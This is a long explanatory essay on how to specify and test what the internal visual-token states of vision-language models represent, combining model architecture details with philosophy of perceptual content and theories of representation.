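# What multimodal models' internal visual states represent: how to describe it and test the description

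## From pixels to internal states, and what it is for a state to present something

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. To answer a question about a photograph, the model computes a long series of internal states, which are patterns of numerical activity that depend on the photograph. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks want to know whether a given state represents the scene as being a particular way, and whether the scene is in fact that way.

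Much of the practical interest in a model's internal visual states comes from their role in errors. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) opens with a red traffic light that a VLM calls green. The model's states may have carried no trace of the red, or they may have encoded it without it affecting the answer. The two failures look the same from outside, but the first calls for better processing of the image and the second for better use of information the model already has. To tell them apart, we need some account of what the states represent, and philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers use "represent" in different ways.

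Most of the difficulties arise even with a simple photograph. Suppose it is 512 by 512 pixels and shows a red mug to the left of a blue bowl on a table.

### From the photograph to the answer

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of VLMs with the typical three parts: a vision encoder, a small connector and a language model. The vision encoder first cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the mug photograph becomes a grid of 32 × 32 patches, 1,024 in all. The model later merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one, which leaves 256 image positions, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gives this count for a grid of this size. A mug 120 pixels across spans four or five positions in each direction, about twenty in all, and those along its edge also cover some of the table.

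Other models divide images differently. Gemma 3, a Google model, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Smaller patches preserve finer detail but make the sequence longer and require more computation. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introductory text, compares this trade-off to choosing a vocabulary of pixels.

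The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer. At each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other positions to each vector. In a typical vision encoder, this information can come from anywhere in the image, so by the last layer the vector at a mug patch may carry information about the bowl. A vector's position in the grid is therefore only a rough guide to what it carries information about.

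The encoder's vectors then pass through the connector, a small trained map into the language model's input space. In Qwen3-VL it is a two-layer network that also does the 2 × 2 merging. The Qwen Team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the encoder and language model as well. Training the connector alone can be surprisingly effective. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) joined three vision encoders to three language models in all nine pairings and trained only the connector. The resulting captions averaged 6.0 on a ten-point scale, compared with 8.5 for a fully trained VLM.

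Their notation is convenient. Write v_i for the encoder's vector at image position i. The connector turns it into p_i = proj(v_i), a vector of the length that the language model expects. The language model then receives a single sequence,

[p_1, …, p_T, e_1, …, e_S],

in which the p's come from the image and the e's are vectors for the pieces of text in the prompt. Every layer of the language model rewrites the whole sequence, and **h_i^(l)** stands for the vector at position i after layer l. When i is an image position, h_i^(l) is the state of a *visual token* at that layer. One can follow the token over the mug's handle from layer to layer and ask at each what has changed.

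In Qwen3-VL, such a change can come from the vision encoder as well as from the language model's own processing. The model takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the visual tokens at the language model's first three layers.

At the end of the prompt, the output layer converts the last position's state into a score for every item in the vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, "left" scores high. Training typically grades only this text output. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* that visual tokens then receive a learning signal only when text positions attend to them. No step in such training checks whether the vector over the mug corresponds to red, so whatever the visual tokens come to represent, they do so because it helped with text.

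### Whether the question can reach the picture

Most language models use causal masking, which lets each position take in information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. Veikherman and colleagues note that in most current VLMs the visual tokens come before the question, so the mask keeps information in the question from reaching them. The state over the mug is therefore the same whether the user asks about the mug's colour or about the bowl.

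Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, checked this on Qwen3-VL-8B and the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B. When they swapped one prompt for another and kept the sequence length fixed, the largest change in any visual-token state was exactly 0.0 at every layer. When they put the prompt before the image, some values in the deeper layers changed by as much as 155.7.

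*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an earlier question changes visual-token states. It compared them with the states the same image produces alone, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, and the difference from 1 came from the system prompt before the image. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. A question about an adult chasing a child moved some patches' states towards words like "adult" and "chase".

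A description of the visual tokens therefore has to include the question only if the question comes before the image. If the image comes first, the last prompt position is the earliest place where a state depends on both the image and the complete question. Most model cards, the documentation developers publish with a model, recommend putting the image first, but some architectures remove this difference between the two orders. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a Google model with unmasked attention over the image and prompt, so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task. T5Gemma 2, one of the models in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, also processes its visual tokens with an encoder that attends in both directions.

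Cross-attention models keep the image vectors outside the language model's sequence, and text positions attend to them through separate layers. The plain version of this design does not update the image vectors from one layer to the next (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025, *CASA*), so there is no series of states h_i^(l) over the mug to follow. If the language model has its own representation of the scene, it must be at text positions.

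Encoder-free models have no vision encoder and feed the patches to the language model through a simple projection. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* announces one such model. Chen and colleagues found that the early language-model layers in their encoder-free models did much of the processing that an encoder would otherwise do. Layer 5 of the language model may therefore be a late stage of visual processing in one VLM and an early stage in another.

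### What a state holds and what it presents

Machine-learning papers often call any internal state a "representation". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes this use of the word as thinner than its use in explaining a model's successes and errors by what its states stand for. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, keep "internal state" as a neutral term for a pattern of activity that may or may not represent anything. This avoids assuming that a state represents something before anyone has checked.

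A state that represents something has a carrier and a content. The carrier (philosophers also say "vehicle") is the activity itself, here one or more vectors h_i^(l). The content is what the state represents to be the case. If a vector's content is that a red mug stands to the left of a blue bowl, the vector itself is still neither red nor to the left of anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* illustrates the difference with two ordinary uses of "contents". The contents of a bucket are the things inside it, while the contents of a newspaper are what its stories report. A printout of every number in h_i^(l) would give the state's full contents in the first sense, but a reader could not learn from it what the state presents.

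A state can be wrong about the scene, so we can specify its content exactly by giving its *accuracy conditions*, which are how the scene would have to be for the state to be correct. The encyclopedia's example is a person who looks into a mirror without realising it and seems to see a red fish ahead, when the fish is behind. Calling the experience inaccurate requires some idea of what would have made it accurate, in this case a red fish ahead. Similarly, if a VLM's state represents the mug as left of the bowl, it is accurate when the mug is left of the bowl. If the mug is on the right, the state *misrepresents* the scene, which means it represents the scene as different from how it is.

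The same entry gives the example of a car in the driveway, which may mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home even though the car itself is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Similarly, an internal state could push a VLM towards a wrong answer without having accuracy conditions, so a wrong answer is not by itself evidence that a state misrepresents. Theories of content differ on what gives a state its accuracy conditions.

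The philosophical debate that supplies these terms is about conscious experience. The encyclopedia defines an experience partly by there being something it is like to have it, and some of the resistance to the idea that experiences have accuracy conditions comes from this. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, held that the sensory part of experience is raw feeling and that only the accompanying judgement is about the world. We can ask what a VLM's states represent without assuming that the model has any experience. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as being 60 degrees. If the room is at 70, we can say that this representation is wrong without settling whether thermostats have minds.

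### Saying what a state represents, and being wrong about it

A *content specification* is a statement that a given state of a given model represents the scene as being a certain way. One example is "In Qwen3-VL-8B, with this photograph as input, the visual tokens over the mug at layer 20 represent the mug as red."

Matching the photograph is neither sufficient nor necessary for a content specification to be true. Somebody who had never opened the model could have written the sentence above by looking at the table, and it would match the picture even if the states at layer 20 represented nothing of the kind. And if the mug were orange but the states represented it as red, the specification would correctly describe an inaccurate state. An *audit* is a test that could show the specification to be false, and its result has to depend on the model's states as well as on the picture.

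Specifications also vary in how much they commit one to. Here are four claims about the mug photograph, from weakest to strongest:

1. Red is encoded in the visual tokens.
2. The visual tokens represent a red mug.
3. They represent the mug as being to the left of the bowl.
4. The model uses this in answering a question about where the mug is.

Information is *encoded* in an internal state if some decoder can recover it from that state. A sufficiently elaborate decoder could even recover it from the raw pixels. Baker and colleagues point out that signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. What counts as encoded therefore depends heavily on how powerful a decoder one allows. Showing that a state encodes the presence of something red also takes many photographs, some with red things in them and some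 without, because a decoder that outputs "red" for one photograph may output it for all of them.

If visual tokens *represent* a red mug, they have accuracy conditions, and recoverable information is not enough to supply those. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, though their visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Similarly, a VLM's states could reverse left and right in every picture. A decoder trained on those states with correct labels would learn to undo the reversal and output the true arrangement every time, so we could not tell from its perfect score that the model had every scene backwards.

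Representing a red mug also requires binding, the assignment of properties to the right objects. The concepts *red*, *blue*, *mug* and *bowl* could all be active when the photograph shows a blue mug and a red bowl. Chalmers similarly notes that *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans".

It is especially easy to credit a model with spatial relations too soon. Every visual token has a place in the grid, and Qwen3-VL's position coding marks its row and column. An outside decoder could therefore find the tokens for the mug and the bowl, compare their columns, and output that the mug is on the left. If only the decoder makes that comparison, left-of is still encoded in the model by the definition above, even though the model never related the two objects to each other.

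Information is *used* when it causally affects the model's later processing or its answer. Encoded information may go unused. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation accesses. A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the information, either. A VLM might say "left" without using this photograph, because captions in its training data tended to put mugs on the left.

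Harding holds that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. On this view, a state that represents the mug as left of the bowl already makes some difference to how the model performs its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about error, so the list is disputed. The claim that the model uses the state to answer is more specific than Harding's condition, because it concerns this photograph and this question. If it is true, replacing the relevant states with those from a photograph in which the mug and bowl have swapped places should, other things being equal, change the answer from "left" to "right".

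## What a description of visual content has to state

A description has to combine the concepts active in a VLM into a claim that could be false, for example that a mug is red and to the left of a bowl. A list of those concepts doesn't specify whether the mug is the red object or the blue one, or which side of the bowl it is on. The list also can't be accurate or inaccurate, because *red* by itself is neither right nor wrong about a scene.

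### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers calls the search for active concepts conceptual interpretability, and argues that we also need *propositional interpretability*, which explains a system by its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, and an attitude is the way a system holds it, for instance as a belief, a goal or a supposition. A false proposition is a mistake if the system believes it, but not if the system only supposes it. For example, when a user asks what would happen if the mug stood on the right, some state of the model may represent it as standing there without the model having made an error. Calling a state a misrepresentation of the photographed scene therefore assumes that the attitude is something like belief.

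Chalmers means "generalized" attitudes, whose objects need not be sentence-like propositions. One example is a mouse's map-like representation of places, which can be right or wrong about where things are even though it doesn't divide into subject and predicate. This seems to fit visual tokens well, since they come in a grid.

The concrete goal is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes that another program would compute from the system's internal workings, perhaps with some facts about its environment. In Chalmers's sample log, a chess player has the goal of winning, judges with a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then adopts the goal of making that move. For the format of an entry, Chalmers turns to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from the physical facts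 about him. An entry gives the attitude, its degree, the time and a sentence that expresses the proposition. For the mug photograph it might look like this:

Belief-like, degree 0.9, layer 20: "______".

A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the active attitudes, or the most significant ones. In January 2025 he judged that no broad and reliable technique for this existed yet.

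It is also unclear what form of content a description should state. Philosophers of perception have proposed several, and they disagree about when a state is accurate. Their arguments about accuracy, or about which differences a state is sensitive to, apply better to VLMs than arguments based on what an experience is like.

### Which mug?

The simplest proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the object itself into the content:

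*o* is red and at L, where *o* is the very mug in front of the camera.

This fits the idea that we see particular things and can be wrong about those very things. But suppose we photograph the mug, replace it with an identical one, and get a second file that matches the first pixel for pixel. With the same prompt and settings, the model's internal states will also match, but their contents will differ because *o* differs. Inspecting the model therefore couldn't show which content a state has. An image from a picture generator may have no *o* at all.

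Many philosophers therefore prefer a content that mentions no particular object:

There is a red mug at L.

Both photographs and the generated image can share this content. A case I have adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice shows the difficulty with it. A photographer stands next to an orange mug and photographs its reflection in a mirror, under lighting that makes the mug look red. In the picture, the mug appears to be behind the mirror, at location L. By coincidence, there is a red mug at L. The content "there is a red mug at L" is therefore true, although the mug in the picture is neither red nor at L. A benchmark that compared the model's states with an inventory of the room would miss this error.

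A compromise is to describe the content with a gap, as in "____ is a red mug at L". An object fills the gap only when the perceiver is in perceptual contact with it. In the mirror case, the orange mug fills the gap and makes the content false, which is the right result. This suggests that researchers can look for the gapped part in a VLM's states, while the history of the photograph determines what fills the gap.

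All three proposals assume that the state is about objects. The philosopher Austen Clark, however, argues that experience attributes colours only to places. A specification along these lines would read "red at these twenty image positions" and leave open whether the red belongs to one thing. Given how visual tokens work, it may be wise to start with such a specification and require further evidence before writing "mug".

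### Sets of possibilities and ways of presenting them

The content of a state could also be a set of *possible worlds*, meaning complete ways things might be. The content of the state over the mug would be the set of all worlds in which a red mug stands to the left of a blue bowl, and the state would be accurate if the actual world were in that set. More specific contents are smaller sets. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker favour this view because they think that representing a situation means separating the worlds where it holds from those where it doesn't. The view also doesn't require sentence-like structure, so it can cover maps and pictures.

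The theory cannot distinguish between impossible scenes. M. C. Escher drew a staircase on which one could walk downstairs forever and keep returning to the start. No possible world contains such a staircase, so the drawing's content is the empty set. A state that represented our mug as both left and right of the bowl would also have the empty set as its content, even though the two errors are very different.

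A description in terms of possible worlds also leaves out how a system grasps a situation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* observes. "The mug is left of the bowl" and "the bowl is right of the mug" are true in exactly the same worlds. If a VLM reliably answered a question phrased the first way but failed when it was phrased the second way, such a description could not express the difference.

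Followers of the logician Gottlob Frege add *modes of presentation*, which are different ways of presenting the same object or property. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can accept a claim about one and doubt the same claim about the other. In perception, the main reason for adding modes is perceptual constancy, in which an object's properties look stable as viewing conditions change. A table can look uniformly brown although a painter would need several paints to depict it, and a departing train does not seem to shrink. Similarly, the shaded side of our mug may have pixels closer to brown than to red. A state that represented that side as both red all over and brown would contradict itself. On the Fregean view, the state represents a single property, red, under modes that vary with the light.

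Modes of presentation are hard to define. Identifying them with the different vectors that carry the same content in a VLM would require a criterion for which differences between vectors matter, since many may not. A clearer option is to specify two properties, the colour of the mug's surface and the light falling on it, but this works only if the model's states separate the two.

### Left from where?

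A mug that is to the left of a bowl for one viewer is to the right of it for someone sitting across the table. The mug's position in the room is the same for both, so a specification that contains "left" has to include a viewpoint. One method uses *centred worlds*, which are possible worlds with a marked viewpoint and sometimes a time. Another leaves a blank for the viewer, as in "left of the bowl as seen from ____".

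For people, this raises the question of how a creature that knows little about itself can represent things in relation to itself. A VLM raises a corresponding problem because it has no body at the scene. The camera's position is the obvious choice of centre, but a state could instead concern left and right in the image. The two agree in an ordinary photograph but not in a horizontally flipped one.

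The philosopher Christopher Peacocke built viewpoint into a form of content that he considers basic. In *Scenarios, concepts and perception* (2009), he proposes to specify an experience by "ways of filling out the space around the perceiver" that are consistent with its being correct. A *scenario* has an origin and three axes: front to back, left to right and up to down. Locate each point by its distance and direction from the origin. A filling *f* then assigns to every point either empty space or a surface with a colour, a texture and an orientation. The content is the set S of all fillings consistent with the state's being correct. Once we place the origin and axes at a real position and time, the state is accurate if and only if

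f_actual ∈ S,

where f_actual is how the space really is filled.

For the mug photograph, we can put the origin at the lens. Every filling in S might have a curved red surface about 60 centimetres ahead and a little to the left, with a blue one to its right. The back of the mug doesn't show, so S can record what the state leaves open by including some fillings where the back is chipped and others where it isn't. The specification can use centimetres without implying that the model has a concept of them. Sedivy (1996), in *Must Conceptually Informed Perceptual Experience Involve Non-Conceptual Content?*, quotes Peacocke as insisting that the describer's concepts need not be the perceiver's own.

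However, scenarios leave out some of what we want to know about a model. A scenario that puts a red surface on the left and a blue one on the right already makes the first left of the second, so it can't distinguish a model that relates the mug to the bowl from one that only locates each of them. It also doesn't classify the red surface as a mug. Peacocke himself uses a second kind of content alongside scenarios, and a description of a VLM would probably need at least a spatial layout and a list of the relations and categories that the model represents explicitly.

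### Finer than words, or less than certain

"Red" covers many shades, and a state may represent one that has no English name. Peacocke argued that perception is finer-grained than the perceiver's concepts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *nonconceptual content*, which is content a perceiver can have without possessing the concepts needed to specify it. Sedivy replies that a person can think of the exact colour as "that shade", which is a concept, though not a descriptive one.

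Whichever side of this dispute is right, a reader who can't see the mug learns nothing from "that shade" in a written log. Chalmers expects a log of perceptual states to need either a way of giving the reader the experience or a less rich substitute, such as a mathematical specification of redness. For the mug, the substitute could be a region in a colour space. The region should be no smaller than the evidence supports, since content can also be coarse. *In Defense of Perceptual Content* (Schellenberg, 2017) points out that we can represent two lines as different in length without representing any specific difference. A VLM might likewise represent the mug as nearer than the bowl without representing how far away either is, and a specification in centimetres would then be false.

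Uncertainty is harder to accommodate. Suppose a model's state favours red over orange by 70 to 30 as the colour of a mug. Some philosophers conclude from similar cases in perception that such a state can't be simply accurate or inaccurate, whatever the world is like. Chalmers's format can avoid this problem if we put the number in the attitude, so that the model holds "the mug is red" to degree 0.7. The proposition keeps its ordinary accuracy conditions, and we can test the degree by checking, over many pictures, whether about 70 per cent of the mugs that get it are red.

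A state of this kind differs from one with the content "the mug is red or orange", which is fully accurate for either colour and favours neither. It also differs from a score of 0.7 for the word "red" at the output, because the remaining 0.3 may be for "crimson". In that case the uncertainty is about which word to use, not about the mug's colour.

### Accurate about which scene?

Suppose a camera is so close to a painting of a red mug that the canvas fills the frame, and a state in the model represents a red mug half a metre away. The state is wrong about the scene in front of the lens, which is only a flat canvas, but it may be right about the scene in the painting.

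A state's *target* is the scene we judge it against, which is separate from its content. Suppose two artists set out to draw the same table, and one draws it faithfully and the other badly. Their drawings have the same target but different contents, so one can be accurate while the other is not. For a photograph, the target is normally the scene in front of the lens when the shutter opened.

A model can't determine the target from the pixels alone. The philosopher Mohan Matthen argues in *Image Content* that images can't by themselves specify places and times. A user's question can supply the missing information, as in "What did the artist paint?" or "What is hanging on the wall?" But when the image comes before the question, the visual tokens are the same whichever question follows, so the same states could count as accurate for one question and inaccurate for the other. An auditor has to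 specify the target before testing, or a disagreement about which scene is meant will look like an error in the model.

### Whether seeing presents anything as so

All these forms of content assume that a perceptual state has accuracy conditions. The philosopher Charles Travis denies this of conscious perception, which in his view just puts our surroundings before us. If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner, you may wrongly take them to be having an affair. The error is in how you took the scene, and seeing their hands touch was not itself correct or incorrect. As Baz summarises the view, determinate content arises only when someone judges things to be some way.

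In *Are the Senses Silent?*, Wilson (2018) reconstructs Travis's main argument. If an experience represents things as being a certain way, the person having it must be able to recognise what it represents, presumably from how things look. But a lemon looks just like a wax lemon or a lemon-shaped bar of soap, and each possibility would give the experience different accuracy conditions, so looks in this sense don't determine which one it represents. Something can also look to be a lemon in the sense that the circumstances suggest it is one. This sense does select one possibility, but it depends on what the person already believes. In a chemist's shop, the same visual appearance might suggest soap. Travis concludes that no kind of look is both purely perceptual and definite enough to give the experience a content.

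Several philosophers reply that Travis overlooks a simpler kind of look, such as looking red or looking triangular, which involves no comparison with other things. Wilson doubts that this answers Travis, because a white mug can look red under red light, so even the simplest looks may have the same problem. Susanna Siegel objects that looks were never supposed to determine the content of experience. Wilson answers that Travis is asking how the perceiver could recognise the content, whatever determines it.

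Schellenberg argues from perceptual capacities that perception has content. To see a white cup, a person has to distinguish white from other colours and the cup from its surroundings. The same capacities can be used elsewhere, and a person using them can fail to pick out the intended target. Schellenberg concludes that states produced by using these capacities have accuracy conditions. Perception can have content even though one scene allows many descriptions, just as a standard lens and a wide-angle lens produce different photographs of the same scene and both can be accurate.

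I think the argument from looks has little direct force against content specifications for VLMs. It depends on a conscious subject who can recognise what an experience represents, and Wilson notes that Travis allows for representations in the brain that the person is unaware of. A claim about the visual tokens at layer 20 is closer to a claim about those brain representations.

Travis's view does suggest a rival account of a VLM, though. The visual tokens might only make information about the mug available, and nothing in the model would be right or wrong about the mug until a later state determines the model's answer. Describing the visual tokens with a plausible sentence would not refute this account. Schellenberg, who defends perceptual content, makes a similar point about people. Being able to write a sentence that describes how things seem to a perceiver doesn't show that the perceptual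 state itself has that content.

The lemon example has a counterpart in the photograph of the mug. A good enough cardboard cut-out of the mug would produce the same pixels and therefore the same internal states. So the states on that occasion can't by themselves determine whether their content is "a mug" or "a mug or a cut-out of one". If they do represent a mug, that must depend on something else, such as what usually produced states like these during training or how the model goes on to use them.

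## What makes such a description true of a model

Something other than the states themselves must determine whether the states over the red mug represent "a mug" or "a mug or a cut-out of one". Philosophers have proposed four kinds of fact that might do this: the information a state carries, how later processing uses the state, the function it acquired through selection or training, and a match in structure between a set of states and a set of things in the world. Most current theories combine several of these. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) write in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that philosophers of cognitive science largely agree that content requires both an information-carrying causal link to the world and a history of selection or learning, though they disagree about the details.

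The theories disagree about simple cases. A *direction* in the space of visual-token states is a vector w with as many entries as a state h, and the product w · h measures how far the state points that way. Suppose that at layer 20 this product is equally high for photographs of red mugs and red jars, and low for almost everything else. It's not obvious what a high value represents.

### Information favours "mug or jar"

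On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this theory to probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property of the scene from a model's internal states. On this theory, a successful probe is nearly all the evidence needed to show that the states represent that property.

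The usual measure is mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a property Z before we look at the state, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show a red mug, 100 show a red jar and 800 show neither. The direction is active for all the mugs and jars and for nothing else. Uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a mug starts at 0.47 bits. When the direction is active, mug and jar are equally likely, which leaves one full bit of uncertainty in a fifth of the photographs, or 0.2 bits on average. The direction therefore carries 0.27 bits about mugs. Uncertainty about "mug or jar" starts at 0.72 bits and falls to zero, so the direction carries 0.72 bits about that.

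The numbers are made up, but the result is general. No property does better than that of being one of the things that activate the state, and under that description the state is never wrong. This is the *disjunction problem*. If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, every apparent error becomes a correct representation of something on a longer list. For example, if a good cardboard cut-out also reliably activates the state, the description changes from "mug or jar" to "mug, jar or cut-out".

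Fred Dretske, who developed the best-known informational theory, used a stricter notion of information, on which a state carries the information that *p* only if *p* is true. To allow for error, a theory that uses this notion must let a state represent *p* without carrying the information that *p*. Something other than the information the state currently carries must then connect it with *p*.

### What later layers do with it

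Suppose that when the direction is active, later layers raise the probability of "mug" and of answers saying the object has a handle and would suit hot coffee. Those answers would be right for a mug but are wrong for the jar. On a theory that ties content to use, the model is treating the jar as a mug, so the state misrepresents it. Baker and colleagues describe this kind of error as an "as if" effect. For example, a hand closes on empty air because an internal state had the effect it would have had if an object were there.

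But later layers might combine the direction with another that responds to handles, so that the model answers "mug" when there is a handle and "jar" when there isn't. The direction would then do the same job well in both cases, and "red vessel" would describe its content better than "red mug".

How a system uses a state therefore settles what the state represents in some cases where the information it carries does not, but not in all. A frog's optic tectum, a visual region of its brain, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at prey. Researchers have known this for decades and, as Baker and colleagues report, still disagree about whether the state represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Snapping is appropriate under either description where frogs live, so the frog's use of the state does not decide between them.

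Use theories also need a standard of success. A VLM that answers "mug" for every red jar could be wrong about jars, or it could be correctly using "mug" as its own word for both mugs and red jars. Baker and colleagues give a similar example from the human brain, where a region that responds to faces also responds to electrical outlets that look like them. The response to the outlet is an error if the region's task is to find other people, but if we leave the task open, the region correctly represents "face or outlet". Researchers who disagree about the task will disagree about the content, and observing the response more closely won't resolve their disagreement.

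Some philosophers identify use with a state's role inside the system, such as which inferences it supports. Harding notes that this works more easily for properties of the input, such as grammatical number, than for properties of the world. To explain how a state represents the mug itself, the theory needs either a separate account of reference or roles that extend outside the model.

### What training selected it for

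Function theories use history to set the standard of success. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Natural selection favoured these neurons because information about edges helped animals behave appropriately, so detecting edges is their function. They misrepresent when a drawing such as Kanizsa's triangle makes them respond to an edge that isn't there.

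For a VLM, the relevant history is training. Each update changes the weights in a way that should reduce the model's error on its training examples, so a response tends to persist if it helps reduce that error. Whether this counts as selection is debatable, but some prominent theories, including Nicholas Shea's, accept learning as well as selection.

Whether the direction misrepresents our red jar depends on the training data. Suppose the captions distinguished mugs from jars, and responding to jars only ever increased the model's error. Then the direction persisted because it responded to mugs, and its response to a jar is a misrepresentation. If careless captioners wrote "mug" under both, responding to jars helped just as much, and "mug or jar" is the better description. But if the training data contained no red jars, every past success at detecting mugs was equally a success at detecting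 mugs or jars, so the training doesn't support one description over the other. We may still prefer "mug" because it is simpler.

Function theorists disagree about the cut-out. Some, following Karen Neander, emphasise the mechanism that produces a state. Harding notes that they usually deny that an uncooperative environment causes misrepresentation. Here the encoder did exactly what training shaped it to do, so they would probably deny that its state misrepresents the cut-out. Others, following Ruth Millikan, emphasise the processes that use the state. If those processes can work properly only when a mug is present, the state is wrong about the cut-out.

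A VLM also has several training histories, since developers usually train its parts at different times and for different purposes. In models where Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector, captioning errors never changed the weights of the vision encoder or the language model. A layer-20 state in such a model depends on a language model that learned from text, an encoder that learned from some other visual task and a connector that learned to join them. A function theorist would have to work out what their combined history selected for.

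Function theories can explain *reliable misperception*, in which a state is wrong most or all of the time. Prey animals often flee from things that aren't predators, because a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed predator. The state that makes them flee can represent a predator even if it is usually wrong.

The same reasoning applies to a robot whose VLM learned from ordinary photographs but now receives mirrored images from a new camera. Its states carry as much information about the mug's position as before, but each one represents the mug as being on the wrong side, because training associated that state with mugs on the other side. If the developers retrained the model with the new camera until its answers were right again, the same activity would presumably come to represent the opposite side. Function theories don't give a precise moment for this change.

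### Matching structure

Red is more similar to orange than to green. If a model's states for the three colours are related in a corresponding way, and this holds across the whole range of colours, the set of states corresponds to the set of colours much as a map corresponds to a city. On a structural theory, what our direction represents depends on its place among other directions, for instance whether it is closer to the direction for red bowls than to the one for blue mugs.

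In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that shows both the appeal and the limits of this idea. They gave a text-only GPT model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with names, then tested it on codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the pairs were random. They then rotated the whole scheme, so that each code had the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36 per cent.

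The model seems to have learned the structure of the colours, but the same structure also fits the rotated scheme, so structure alone can't determine which state represents red. Left and right pose a similar problem. A mirror image preserves every distance between the objects on a table, so states that match those distances match the mirror image equally well.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that it is trivially easy to find some correspondence between any two sets of things, which is why structural theories also appeal to causal links and history. Matching one model's vectors to another's doesn't remove the problem. If we don't know what makes a vision model's vector about mugs, matching a word to that vector doesn't tell us what makes the word about mugs either. This holds even for precise linear mappings, which researchers have found between the vector spaces of 12 language models and 14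 vision models. Anders Søgaard has proposed that AI systems could make progress on reference by matching a language model's vectors for words to a vision model's vectors for objects, but *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) disputes this.

### The mug's surface or the pixels

"Mug" and "jar" at least both describe things on the table. The direction might instead represent something nearer to the model, such as a pattern of pixels. The mug affects the state only through the pixels, so by a standard theorem of information theory

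I(mug; h) ≤ I(pixels; h).

Information alone therefore never favours the mug over the pixels.

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge uses perceptual constancy as the criterion for perceptual representation. A system has perceptual constancy if it can represent a property as the same despite large changes in sensory input. To meet this criterion, our direction should stay active when the mug moves into shade, turns or recedes. It should also distinguish a red mug in shade from a brown mug in full light, even when the two produce the same pixel values within the mug's outline and only the surroundings differ. A filter that ignored brightness might pass the first test but would fail the second.

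Two identical image files always produce the same states, so the direction can still be described as responding to a large and complicated set of pixel patterns. This is the disjunction problem again. The best reason to prefer "red mug" is that the patterns may have little in common except that red mugs tend to produce them. In that case, "red mug" explains why the model responds to these patterns and predicts which new ones it will respond to. This reason is much weaker if "reddish patch with a loop at the side" predicts the responses equally well.

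Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that image input, often the only reason people call multimodal models "grounded", is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer to things in the world. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by grounding and argue that only *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about, gives a state content of its own. Linking the word "mug" to a vector computed from an image, which they call sensorimotor grounding, connects one internal state to another but does not determine what the image vector is about.

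In their view, a model doesn't need direct contact with things to represent them, because people put information about the world into the text they write. Most people who think about enriched uranium have never been near any, but their thoughts are still about uranium. If developers fine-tune a language model to give accurate answers, training favours internal states because of the information they carry about the world.

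An early version of the paper uses a thought experiment to show that rich sensory input isn't sufficient either. An implant records everything people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect words with sights and movements in great detail, but it would have access only to recordings. The early version also identifies no obvious way for CLIP's training, in which the model learns to match images with captions, to give its states the function of carrying information about the world. It presents this function as more likely in models that add images to a language model, especially if developers also tune them for truthfulness.

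In a post about the final version, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a model that takes pixels as input can represent more than pixel patterns only if it has learned in the right way. They point to recent robot-control models, whose training combines perception, action and success. For example, a robot arm that reaches for a red mug succeeds only if there is a mug to grasp.

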